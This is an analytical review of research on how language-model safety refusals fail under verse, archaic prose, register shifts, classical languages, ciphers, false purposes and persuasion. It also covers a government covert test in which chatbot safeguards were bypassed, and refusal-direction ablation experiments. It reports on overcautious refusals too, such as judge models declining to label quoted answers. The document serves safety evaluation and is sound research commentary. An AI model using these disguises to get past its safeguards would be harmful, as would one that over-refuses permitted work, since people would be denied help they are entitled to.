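Bisconti and colleagues' comparison of poems with prose mixes a change of register with hidden intent. They describe the change of style as their only manipulation, apart from some minor drift in meaning, but their poems use metaphor and narrative in place of direct phrasing, so many of them also partly hide the aim. The instruction that Sorokoletova and colleagues print for rewriting the 1,200 prompts asks for concealment as well as verse. The poems were also 3.3 times as long as the prose versions on average.

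Sorokoletova and colleagues added and removed poetic devices in 30 verse–prose pairs to find out which features mattered. Removing rhyme moved 5 of the 30 poems towards a refusal, and adding it to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers. They attributed those seven changes to vocabulary, because finding a rhyme had meant replacing an explicit word with a milder one. Moving the explicit words from the prose versions into the poems changed the outcomes, but swapping more neutral words did not. They conclude that the failures come from a build-up of unusual features together with the loss of explicit words, rather than from any single poetic device.

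If the lack of explicit words in the poems explains much of the rise, the models' safeguards depend heavily on vocabulary. The safeguards would still be tied to surface features, but verse itself would be less of a problem than the headline result suggests. A tester could check this by including poems that keep the explicit words and prose of the same length that drops them. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), a commentary on the poetry test, calls for poems with a specified metre and criticises the test for leaving out experimental prose. Including such prose would help to show whether models react to verse or to odd writing in general.

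Another useful check is to reverse the change of style. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) found that emotional wording raised the rate of unsafe responses and that neutral rewording lowered it again.

### Scholarly and archaic prose

In April 2026 Icaro Lab extended the idea to other kinds of writing. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote AILuminate prompts in five styles, including fiction, official jargon and archaic religious prose. Their benchmark has 7,047 items, and they tested 31 models. The original prompts got unsafe answers 3.84% of the time. The rewritten prompts got unsafe answers 55.75% of the time according to the abstract, or 55.14% according to the results section.

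Archaic religious prose had the highest rate, at 64.7% (65.0% in the abstract), and a rambling memoir had the lowest, at 36.8%. Anthropic's models had the lowest average of any developer, at 16.7%. Individual models ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

These figures don't measure the effect of archaic wording alone, because each item also gave the model a scholarly task to perform on the text. When a model complied, its safety training may not have carried over to the archaic wording (mismatched generalisation), or the instruction to do the task may have overridden that training (competing objectives). Galisai and colleagues designed the items to exploit both. Each style also had its own task, so even the 28-point difference between the archaic prose and the memoir could come from the tasks.

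To separate the two effects, a tester would need two more versions of each request. One would put the plain request inside the scholarly task, and the other would use the archaic style without any task.

Some indirect evidence comes from five models that appear in both of Icaro Lab's tests. These are their unsafe-response rates, in per cent:

| Model | Verse, 2025 | Humanities styles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
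| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 25.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 23.3 | 59.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.4 | 63.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.6 | 61.5 |

All five models did worse on the humanities items, and the two that had handled verse best worsened by 25 and 47 percentage points. Both tests started from AILuminate prompts, so the topics were similar. The added tasks seem a plausible cause of the difference, but the styles and two of the three judges also changed. Whatever the cause, a model's result on poems is a poor guide to how it will handle other unusual writing.

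The judging method may have inflated the later rates. Under the printed instructions, judges see the model's answer but not the request, and must mark an answer as unsafe when they are uncertain. To count as safe, an answer must also refuse in some way. If a model misses the hidden request and writes a harmless essay about the letter, it hasn't refused, so a judge following these rules might mark the essay as unsafe. A flat refusal of an original prompt would rarely leave such doubt, so the errors would mostly affect the rewritten items.

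DeepSeek V3.2 rewrote the prompts, served as one of the judges and was one of the tested models, with a rate of 74.5%. Galisai and colleagues sent uncertain cases to human reviewers but don't report how often people agreed with the judges. They include no harmless counterparts to the prompts and don't check whether the unsafe answers were accurate or useful.

The results by type of harm also have limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe answers to the items on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 90.7% of them. The published percentages imply about 45 such items for each model, so the true rate for either Claude model could still be as high as 6%. A filter rather than the model itself might also have stopped some of those requests. The paper's "cyber offence" category consists of privacy violations and intellectual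 property, so Opus's rate of 26.3% there does not measure how often it helps with hacking.

### Formal and casual writing

Few people send a chatbot poems or sermons, but almost everyone switches between formal and casual writing. Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, tested the effect of this in Bengali. Their 879 prompts consist of roughly 175 harmful requests in five versions, on subjects that matter in Bangladesh, such as fraud on mobile payment services. They sent the prompts to 18 models, and an LLM judge separated answers that gave partial help from fully harmful ones. The rates are in per cent:

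| Version | Partly or fully harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 50.4 | 18.7 |
| English, from a supposed researcher | 53.4 | 20.8 |
| Formal Bengali, as a newspaper report | 63.3 | 13.5 |
| Casual Bengali mixed with English | 45.8 | 7.7 |
| Official Bengali, from a named institution | 55.7 | 14.0 |

Islam and colleagues compared formal and casual versions of the same requests. The formal versions got partly or fully harmful answers 17 percentage points more often, a larger gap than the 13 points between plain English and formal Bengali.

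Formal Bengali prompts were less safe than plain English ones only if partial help counts as unsafe. They got the most answers with some harmful content, but plain English prompts got more fully harmful answers. Models often responded to the formal prompts with a mock newspaper article that included general tactics or sources of supply. One of the researchers read 200 of the partly or fully harmful answers and found that 97% took this form.

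This comparison is closer to a test of register than the poems or the humanities items, because both versions are in Bengali and are ordinary kinds of writing. But the formal version presents the request as journalism and the casual one as a friend's plea for help, so the purpose changes along with the style. Giving the writer an institutional role in English raised the rate by only 2.9 points, which makes it less likely that a stated purpose explains the whole 17-point gap. Still, presenting the writer as a journalist may raise the rate more than presenting them as a researcher. Asking for the same newspaper article in casual Bengali would separate the effect of style from that of purpose.

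Unfamiliar vocabulary can't easily explain the gap between the two registers, because the formal and casual versions both use terms that are almost absent from open English safety datasets. Islam and colleagues searched twelve of these datasets, with 80,587 prompts in all, for 20 terms connected with harms in Bangladesh and found only one occurrence of one term. That absence might help explain why safeguards are weak on these subjects.

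Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 570 of the prompts, which native speakers then reviewed, and it also judged the answers. Human-written prompts drew partly or fully harmful answers less often (47.6%) than Claude's (56.9%), but a second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reproduced the main findings. The people who checked the labels often disagreed about what counted as unsafe, with agreement of 0.586 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The benchmark has no harmless versions of its prompts, so it can't show whether a model that resists the newspaper style would also refuse to help a real journalist.

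### Latin, Sanskrit and Classical Chinese

Classical languages seem like an ideal case of mismatched generalisation, because pretraining data contains a good deal of Latin and safety training data presumably contains very little. *Obscure but Effective* (2026) reports that attack prompts in Classical Chinese, Latin and Sanskrit, refined by automated search, nearly always got harmful answers from the models tested.

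An automated search keeps changing a prompt until it works. The final success rate therefore combines the effect of the language with the effect of many attempts and of whatever disguise the search has settled on. Suppose a model has these unsafe-response rates:

| | English | Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4% | 10% |
| Prompt refined by a search | 96% | 99% |

In this invented example, Latin more than doubles the rate for plain requests, but a researcher who sees only the 99% can't know that. The search might also reach 99% if the plain Latin rate were 2%, which would mean Latin makes the model safer. Running the same search in English would help only a little, because both rates would be too close to the maximum to differ much.

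Translation can also affect elaborate attacks and plain requests in opposite ways. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* reports a test of two small models on translated jailbreak prompts, many of them long role-play scenarios. The refusal rate was 27.8 percentage points higher in Bengali than in English for one model and 41.1 points higher for the other. When the models did answer, their responses were also less harmful outside English, averaging 51 and 55 on a 100-point scale compared with 73 in English. The paper attributes this to the models following the scenarios less competently, and recommends reporting direct and adversarial requests separately.

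The basic control for Latin is therefore a plain translation of explicit harmful requests, made by specialists without adding a disguise or a task. The tester would send each version the same number of times. Adding Italian would show whether Latin weakens refusals more than a modern language other than English does. Mandarin could serve the same purpose for Classical Chinese, and Hindi for Sanskrit. Testing archaic English would show the effect of an old style without a change of language.

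Plain translation into Latin is difficult because Romans had no words for malware or nerve gas, so the translator has to borrow the modern term or describe the thing. A borrowed term might trigger a safeguard that recognises the word, whereas a description could hide the aim much as a euphemism does. Testing both versions would show how much of any effect comes from vocabulary.

Someone then has to check that the requests are still harmful. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* used a program to score machine translations of harmful prompts into five Indian languages, and the average score was 0.866 out of 1. The score measures general fluency and accuracy and can't confirm that a request is still harmful, so native speakers reviewed a small sample. Latin has no native speakers to do this, and a classicist may not know enough chemistry to notice that a dangerous detail is missing.

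The answers need similar checks. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* audited 200 supposedly safe Chinese and Hindi answers from small models and found that only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In 51.5%, the model declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. In a separate check, the researchers asked models to summarise the harmful goal in English and label its intent. That check would also work well for Latin, alongside harmless Latin requests to measure over-refusal.

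Limits on answer length can also distort the comparison. Writing in non-Latin scripts usually takes more tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, so a fixed limit would cut off more answers in Sanskrit than in English and make the Sanskrit answers look less harmful.

There don't seem to be any public results for plain translation into a historical language with these controls, or any public tests of literary style on models released since mid-2026. The humanities benchmark appeared in April 2026, so its rates describe models that are at least six months old.

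## What happens when code words or a false purpose hide the intent?

Many of the poems and scholarly rewrites in Icaro Lab's tests also hid what the writer wanted, so concealment may have caused some of the failures that seem to come from style. People can hide an aim in several ways, and some leave the reader many more clues than others.

### Four ways to hide an aim

In *encoded text*, the writer converts the whole request using a fixed rule, such as Morse code. If a boy hands the assistant in the fireworks shop a note in dots and dashes, the assistant can read exactly what he wants if they know Morse, because nothing is missing from the note.

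With *substituted words*, the writer replaces the words that would reveal the intent. If the boy says "candles" and means fireworks, the assistant needs to know what "candles" stands for. Sometimes the rest of the message makes this clear, such as when he asks how far back to stand, which few people ask about candles. Without such clues, even a perfect reader will think that the boy wants candles.

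A *community euphemism* or slang term also needs a key, but a whole group shares it. Members can recover the meaning, as can anyone who has read enough of the group's writing. Even they may be unsure, because the expression often has an innocent meaning too. A *dog whistle* is a political phrase that sounds ordinary to most people but carries a second, often hateful, message for those who know it.

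With a *false purpose*, the writer asks openly for something but lies about the reason. For example, a man says he wants fireworks for his daughter's birthday when he plans to frighten a neighbour with them. The assistant understands the whole message but can't tell what he intends, because an honest father would have used the same words.

In the first three cases, a model usually has to work out the meaning before it can help. An assistant who takes "candles" literally will sell the boy candles, which does no harm. If a model answers a coded request with the harmful information the writer wanted, it must have decoded the request at least roughly, so a safeguard that responded to meaning would have had a chance to catch it. Coded hate speech is a partial exception, because a model asked to tidy up a slogan can pass on a dog whistle it hasn't detected. A request with a false purpose is different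 because a model can answer it fully without identifying the real purpose.

### Slang, ciphers and persuasion in SORRY-Bench

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared several of these disguises on the same requests. They assembled 440 requests, ten on each of 44 topics from fraud and harassment to legal advice, and phrased them as plain instructions. They made 20 more versions of each, using six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four encodings and ciphers, and five languages other than English. They tested 56 models on the plain requests and eight of those models on the 8,800 variations.

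They measured the fulfilment rate, the share of answers with substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if the answer opens with a warning. All other answers, including nonsense, count as refusals. They trained a small model on 2,640 human-labelled answers to judge the responses. Its agreement with people was 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

The table gives fulfilment rates in per cent, calculated by adding the published changes to each model's rate on the plain requests. "Misrepresentation" is the persuasion technique closest to a false purpose. The last column shows the lowest and highest rates across the four encodings.

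| Model | Plain | Slang | Misspelt | Technical terms | Misrepresentation | Encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 42 | 35 | 49 | 95 | 0–46 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 19 | 16 | 31 | 80 | 0–2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | 27 | 30 | 32 | 51 | 0–2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 44 | 36 | 45 | 80 | 0–3 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | 14 | 30 | 35 | 84 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35 | 31 | 33 | 48 | 77 | 1–5 |
| Mistral 7B | 67 | 56 | 69 | 83 | 89 | 0–2 |
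| OpenChat 3.5 | 68 | 68 | 69 | 76 | 91 | 0–1 |

Encoding a request made seven of the eight models look almost perfectly safe, but mostly because they couldn't read it. Mistral helped with two-thirds of the plain requests but almost none of the encoded ones. GPT-4o could apparently read some of the encodings. Compared with plain requests, it helped more often with two encodings and less often with the other two. These results fit mismatched generalisation. Researchers have since published many attacks based on ciphers or substituted words, and some have succeeded against models that refuse the plain request.

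Technical terms may be the best evidence of surface coverage in the table. Replacing everyday words with specialist ones keeps the meaning and can make it more precise, yet all eight models helped more often when the wording was technical, by 8 to 19 percentage points. No other writing style raised the rate in every model. But specialist words might also suggest that the writer is a professional, so some of the rise could come from an implied purpose.

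Slang had no consistent effect. GPT-4o helped 12 percentage points more often with slang requests and 14 points more often with requests in an uncommon dialect, while Mistral helped 11 points less often with slang. With 440 requests per version, chance alone could produce differences of about five points, so most of the results for misspellings could be noise.

GPT-4o's rates in Malayalam, Tamil, Marathi, Chinese and French were all within 4 points of its English rate. But slang and technical terms changed its results, so its safeguards did not depend on meaning alone. A test that covered only languages would have missed this. Gemma had the opposite pattern. Slang made it slightly safer, but translation into Tamil raised its rate by 56 points.

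Xie and colleagues asked models to judge whether an answer was a refusal, but some declined because the material quoted an unsafe request. This is over-refusal caused by wording, since labelling an answer harms no one.

The fulfilment rate doesn't exactly measure unsafe responses, because the 44 topics include some that developers deliberately allow, such as advice on adult subjects, which OpenAI's published rules permitted by May 2024. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the only model that consistently refused to give legal advice, which lowered its rate without obviously making anyone safer. All the requests are potentially unsafe, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would refuse an innocent question in slang.

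Developers have replaced all eight models, but researchers still use the variations. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a paper on refusals that draw on psychology, lists 19 of the variations as a test of how robust refusals are. Results on the rewritten prompts in the 2026 humanities benchmark suggest that disguised requests still get past many newer models.

### Meanings that only a community knows

The slang versions in SORRY-Bench reword a request without hiding its intent, so they test style more than hidden meaning. Testing euphemism requires checking whether the model can identify a term's coded meaning and whether this affects its response.

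To test how a model handles the South-East Asian insult "banana", a tester could collect messages that use the word as an insult, messages about fruit, and messages that state the insult outright. She could then ask the model what the word means in each message and, in a separate conversation, ask it to moderate the same messages. If the model explains the insult correctly but approves the message, it has the knowledge but fails to apply it. If it can't explain the insult, it probably needs more text from the region. If it flags the messages about fruit, it is reacting to the word alone.

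Testing only whether a model can define a dog whistle would probably make the model look better than it is. The leading models in XL-SafetyBench often missed a local taboo when it was only a passing detail of a request. People usually mention dog whistles in passing too, so a model may miss one that it could define if asked.

Models may also lack the vocabulary, as the near absence of Bangladeshi terms from open safety datasets suggests. Adding such terms would help until people changed them. If moderators remove an expression, the group using it can agree on a new one within days, and a model trained the year before will have learned only the new term's innocent meaning.

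Even a filter that covers every code word will raise false alarms, because code words also have innocent meanings. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 posts containing a phrase use it in its hateful sense. A filter that blocks the phrase catches all 200 but also blocks 9,800 innocent posts. If a better filter uses context to catch 90% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags only 5% of the innocent ones, it flags 180 hateful posts and 490 innocent ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms are false. Writers of hateful posts may choose the phrase because its innocent meaning lets them deny the hateful one.

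### A reason nobody can check

Misrepresentation raised the average fulfilment rate of the eight models in SORRY-Bench by 45 points, from 36% to 81%, far more than any of the writing styles did. But the false claim itself may not have caused most of the rise, because an appeal to logic, which needn't involve any lie about the writer, raised the rate by 40 points. The other three persuasion techniques raised it by 27 to 42 points.

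Perhaps any argument for complying has this effect, or perhaps the requests lost some of their explicit wording when they became arguments. Xie and colleagues also warn that answers to such prompts can look like helpful lists without delivering what the writer asked for, which makes them harder to judge. Islam and colleagues' results also suggest caution, since claiming to be a researcher made little difference in their English prompts, though they used different requests and models.

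How much should a model trust a reason it can't check? Let $p$ be the share of people asking a particular question who mean harm. When someone gives a reason, that share becomes $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{share of malicious askers who give this reason}}{\text{share of honest askers who give it}}.$$

If both groups give the reason equally often, the last fraction is 1 and the reason provides no evidence of intent. The reason can even count against the writer. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask about overdoses of a certain drug means harm, and 5% of the honest askers mention being a nurse. If the claim becomes a well-known trick and 50% of the malicious askers make it, then about one in 100 self-described nurses means harm, ten times the rate among all askers. Real nurses will then look more suspicious for mentioning their job.

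However, a safeguard doesn't always have to detect the writer's aim, because it can be based on what the answer would let someone do. Most people who ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix want to avoid an accident, so a model should answer, even if a few are lying. Instructions for building a bomb would do honest people very little good and could help someone kill many others, so a model should refuse to give them, whatever reason the writer offers. Much information, such as drug doses and computer security, falls between these cases, and this is where a false purpose is most useful to an attacker.

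### Covert tests by the US government

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether commercial chatbots would help someone plan an attack. It reported the results in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, dated 16 October 2026 and released to the public on 18 November.

The investigators chose the four most-used platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about an explosive device and the other two to a scenario about the electrical grid. They posed as ordinary users, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026). The developers didn't know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

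All four platforms produced information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The investigators triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals, removed text or a suspended account, but bypassed them each time. They checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that the plans were largely viable.

GAO attributes its success to "common safeguard-bypassing techniques" and hasn't published its prompts. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that the investigators disguised both the wording and the purpose of their requests. If so, the tests mixed several of the four cases, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The article lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which have successors.

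GAO's tests show that a determined person could get past the safeguards on each platform, but they don't show how often an attempt would succeed. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results don't support comparisons between platforms. The investigators also drew partly on outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together.

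It is also unclear how much the chatbots added. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms combined it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Anthropic asked whether this was any better than an ordinary internet search. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit. OpenAI objected that the report doesn't always separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators'. Some of the material, including maps, was also inaccurate.

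According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI later gave its newer GPT-6 Astra model the requests behind 325 of the responses and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. The article mentions no verification from outside the company. A replay is also an easier test for the model than the original, because it uses fixed requests, while an investigator can change the next message after a refusal.

The companies all say that they have strengthened their safeguards. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, told GAO that it had improved the model's ability to refuse requests with harmful intent "even when that intent is hidden" (Scripps News, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*). If code words hide the intent, a model could recognise it by decoding them. But if a single request gives a believable false purpose, a model with no other evidence can refuse it only by also refusing honest people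 who send the same words.

A long conversation can provide such evidence, since a series of questions may reveal an aim that no single question does. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't determine whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

### Can any filter judge meaning perfectly?

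Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that filtering by meaning has limits that better training can't remove. They use "censorship" to mean any method a provider uses to restrict a model's inputs or outputs. A *syntactic* rule checks the text itself, for example whether it contains a slur from a list. A *semantic* rule checks what the text means, for example whether it explains how to commit a crime.

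Their first argument starts from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. By this theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has a given property of behaviour, such as damaging files, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Language models read and write programs, so no filter can reliably detect every harmful one. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory, but they cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is hard on real machines too.

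Their second argument covers texts of limited length. It rests on three assumptions:

1. If a text is forbidden, a reversibly disguised version of it is also forbidden, provided that the recipient can undo the disguise.
2. The model can apply any disguise that the user describes.
3. The filter doesn't know which disguises the recipient can undo.

Some reversible rule can turn any forbidden text, such as bomb instructions, into any allowed text, such as a bread recipe, even if the rule is just a codebook with one entry. The recipient may have that codebook, so the recipe may be the instructions in disguise, and the filter must forbid it. The same reasoning applies to every other allowed text. The filter must therefore block everything ($P = \emptyset$) or nothing ($P = \Sigma^n$), where $P$ is the set of allowed texts and $\Sigma^n$ is the set of all texts up to the maximum length.

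The proof is valid, but it relies on the rule that a filter must forbid a text whenever the recipient may have the codebook. That rule makes sense only for a filter that must never let a forbidden text through. The proof doesn't rule out a filter that blocks 99% of harmful answers and few harmless ones, which most developers would be glad to have.

The codebook is also of limited use to an attacker, who must already have the bomb instructions to write an entry that turns them into a bread recipe. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that a real attacker would usually need a general rule, such as encryption, that works without knowing the answer in advance. Encrypted text normally looks like noise, and some filters use this to detect encoded text. But blocking whatever looks strange can also block many harmless messages, as it did in Bengali. A capable model might also be able to hide a message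 in readable prose.

The second assumption was mostly false for the models in SORRY-Bench, seven of which could hardly handle encoded requests. Reading a code and writing in one are different skills, but a model that struggles to read a code will probably struggle to write in it too. Glukhov and colleagues expected tools that run programs to make the assumption more realistic. GPT-4o's results suggest that more capable models will satisfy it more often even without such tools.

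Their third argument is that a user can get past a filter without a cipher by asking for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and combining them afterwards. For example, code that encrypts files is part of ordinary backup software and also part of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Because each request is harmless by itself, even a filter that interprets every message perfectly will allow them all. The user must know how to combine the pieces, which will stop some beginners, although Glukhov and colleagues suspect that the model might supply that knowledge too. This argument applies to practical filters more directly than the theorems do.

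None of this excuses a model that fails to protect ordinary users. The second theorem covers only cases in which the recipient knows something that the filter doesn't. A question about self-harm in Bengali or slang isn't in a private code, and any competent reader can understand it.

Glukhov and colleagues recommend computer security methods, such as access controls and user monitoring, against determined attackers. A provider could guarantee safe outputs by allowing only texts from an approved list, but this would remove most of the model's usefulness. Access controls would keep the model more useful and can help guard against false purposes, which no reader can detect from the message alone. A hospital could confirm that an account belongs to one of its pharmacists, and the model could then answer her questions about lethal doses without having to infer her purpose.

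## Does the model miss the harm, or recognise it and answer anyway?

When a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba, it may have missed the harm, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. In the fireworks shop, one assistant might sell bangers to a child without knowing that they are fireworks, while another might know this but not connect the sale with the rule about children. A customer can't tell the two apart, because both hand over the box. The owner would want to know the reason for the sale, because explaining what bangers are would help only the first assistant.

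Researchers can look inside a language model to try to tell whether it missed the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. They need an open-weight model for this, because companies don't let outsiders read the internal numbers of systems such as ChatGPT. The tests in this section therefore cover models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the strongest models may work differently.

### Finding a refusal direction

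A language model passes a text's tokens through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). At each layer, it represents each token and its context as a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*. We can treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and check whether harmful requests fall in a different part of the space from harmless ones.

To find out, a researcher runs many prompts of both kinds through the model. She records the activations at one layer when the model reaches the end of each prompt, and averages them for each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives an arrow that points from the harmless group to the harmful one:

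$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Dividing $r$ by its length gives $v$, an arrow of length one. The score for a new prompt with activations $h$ is the projection $s = h \cdot v$, which measures how far $h$ extends in the direction of $v$.

A high score might coincide with refusals without causing them. To check, researchers can remove the arrow from the activations, replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot v)v$, or add a multiple of it, replacing $h$ with $h + \lambda v$. If removal makes the model answer requests it used to refuse, and addition makes it refuse more, the arrow influences refusal and researchers call it a *refusal direction*. Arditi and colleagues showed this for English prompts in 2024.

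### Does the direction carry over to other languages?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tried the same method in 14 languages. (This is a different team from the one behind XSafety.) They used Google Translate to put a set of English prompts into 13 other languages and named the collection PolyRefuse. They then measured how often models complied with 572 harmful prompts in each language. These are some of the compliance rates, in per cent:

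| Model | English | German | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Removing the direction computed from English prompts sharply raised compliance in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, raising compliance close to or above 90% in the other languages. Even in Yoruba, removing the English direction raised Gemma's compliance from 57% to 87%, so most of its remaining Yoruba refusals relied on something shared with English. Adding the English direction cut Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages, but only to 28% in Yoruba.

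Wang and colleagues argue that the model refuses much less in some languages, despite the shared refusal direction, because harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together outside English, which makes them harder for the model to distinguish. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are far apart and near 0 when they overlap. Llama's score was 0.496 in English and between 0.218 and 0.317 in the four other languages they report.

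However, the silhouette score of 0.317 is for Yoruba and the 0.218 is for German. By this measure, Llama separated the two groups better in Yoruba, where it complied with 82.9% of the harmful prompts, than in German, where it complied with 3.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts got a moderate score because they form a compact cluster. That may be right, but then the score can't show that poor separation caused the failures.

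Another of their results suggests a different explanation. The harmful prompts that got past the safeguards lay between the harmless prompts and the refused ones. When the team shifted them toward the refused prompts by the average distance between the two groups, the model refused nearly all of them. Perhaps these prompts already lay in that direction, but not far enough along it for the model to refuse.

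### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that test. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik, and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5 14B. The table gives the model's compliance rates in per cent.

| Language | Unchanged | English direction removed | English direction added |
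|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 99.8 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 1 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 41 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 43 |

The English direction also matters in Bashkir and Tajik. Removing it appears to have little effect because the model already refused few requests in these languages. Ivanova therefore divides the rise in compliance by the largest rise possible. In Bashkir, compliance rose by 9.8 of a possible 12.1 points, or 81%, and the figure for Tajik is 89%. Adding the direction more than halved compliance, but the rate stayed far above the English one.

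In the reverse experiment, by contrast, the effect on English prompts depended on which language the direction came from. The Belarusian direction worked almost as well as the English one, raising compliance from 4.9% to 93.2%, but the Bashkir direction raised it only to 5.9%. Removing the Bashkir direction from Bashkir prompts made the model comply less, and removing the Tajik direction from Tajik prompts changed nothing.

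Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak safeguards don't reliably affect refusal in any language. This is fair for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, which is 63% of the possible rise, and in English from 4.9% to 33.2%.

The way researchers compute the direction may explain the asymmetry. In English, the harmful prompts are also the ones that the model refuses, so the difference between the two averages includes whatever drives refusal. In Bashkir, the model answers most prompts in both groups, so the difference may mostly reflect their subject matter. Before computing each direction, Wang and colleagues also dropped harmful prompts that the model wasn't inclined to refuse. If Ivanova kept that step, she may have had few harmful Bashkir prompts left.

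Translation and the choice of layer could also have weakened the Bashkir result. Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir. She took all the directions from layer 30, but the Bashkir direction aligned best with the English one around layers 35 to 40.

### Scores that are too low to trigger a refusal

A model can separate harmful requests from harmless ones and still answer both. Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 2 on the refusal direction. In English, harmful prompts score 4 and harmless ones score 0, so the model refuses only the harmful ones. In another language, harmful prompts score 1.5 and harmless ones score −1. A researcher who can see these scores could still separate the two groups perfectly with a cutoff at 0, but the model answers every prompt because both scores are below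 2.

This failure would be easy to repair by adding a constant to every score. Adding 1 would raise the harmful prompts to 2.5, above the refusal threshold, and the harmless ones only to 0. Any constant between 0.5 and 3 would work, but one above 3 would make the model refuse everything.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (June 2026) reported a similar pattern in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

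The researchers computed one direction from all ten high-resource languages. Removing it at the most effective layer cut refusals of harmful prompts in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. They then used the direction to score prompts in the remaining languages and calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the model refused few harmful prompts.

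So the scores still separated the two groups, but harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average. When Aziz and colleagues added the direction to Qwen's activations, refusals in these languages rose, but they had to add more of it than in high-resource languages to reach the peak.

They also tried to repair the failures without retraining the models. A small classifier uses the activations to judge whether a prompt is harmful, and the system adds the refusal direction if it is and removes it if it isn't. When they set the threshold for calling a prompt harmful using only high-resource languages, the gap between Llama's refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts shrank from 26.6 to 19.0 percentage points. We would expect this if harmful prompts in low-resource languages fall below a threshold that suits English, because the system would mistake them for harmless and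 weaken the model's refusals further. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language, the gap grew to 41.5 points.

Across all three models, these examples raised refusals of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from about 10% to 12.7%. A third of the harmful prompts still went unrefused, for different reasons in different models:

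| Model | Classifier labelled the prompt harmless | Classifier labelled it harmful, but the model still didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |

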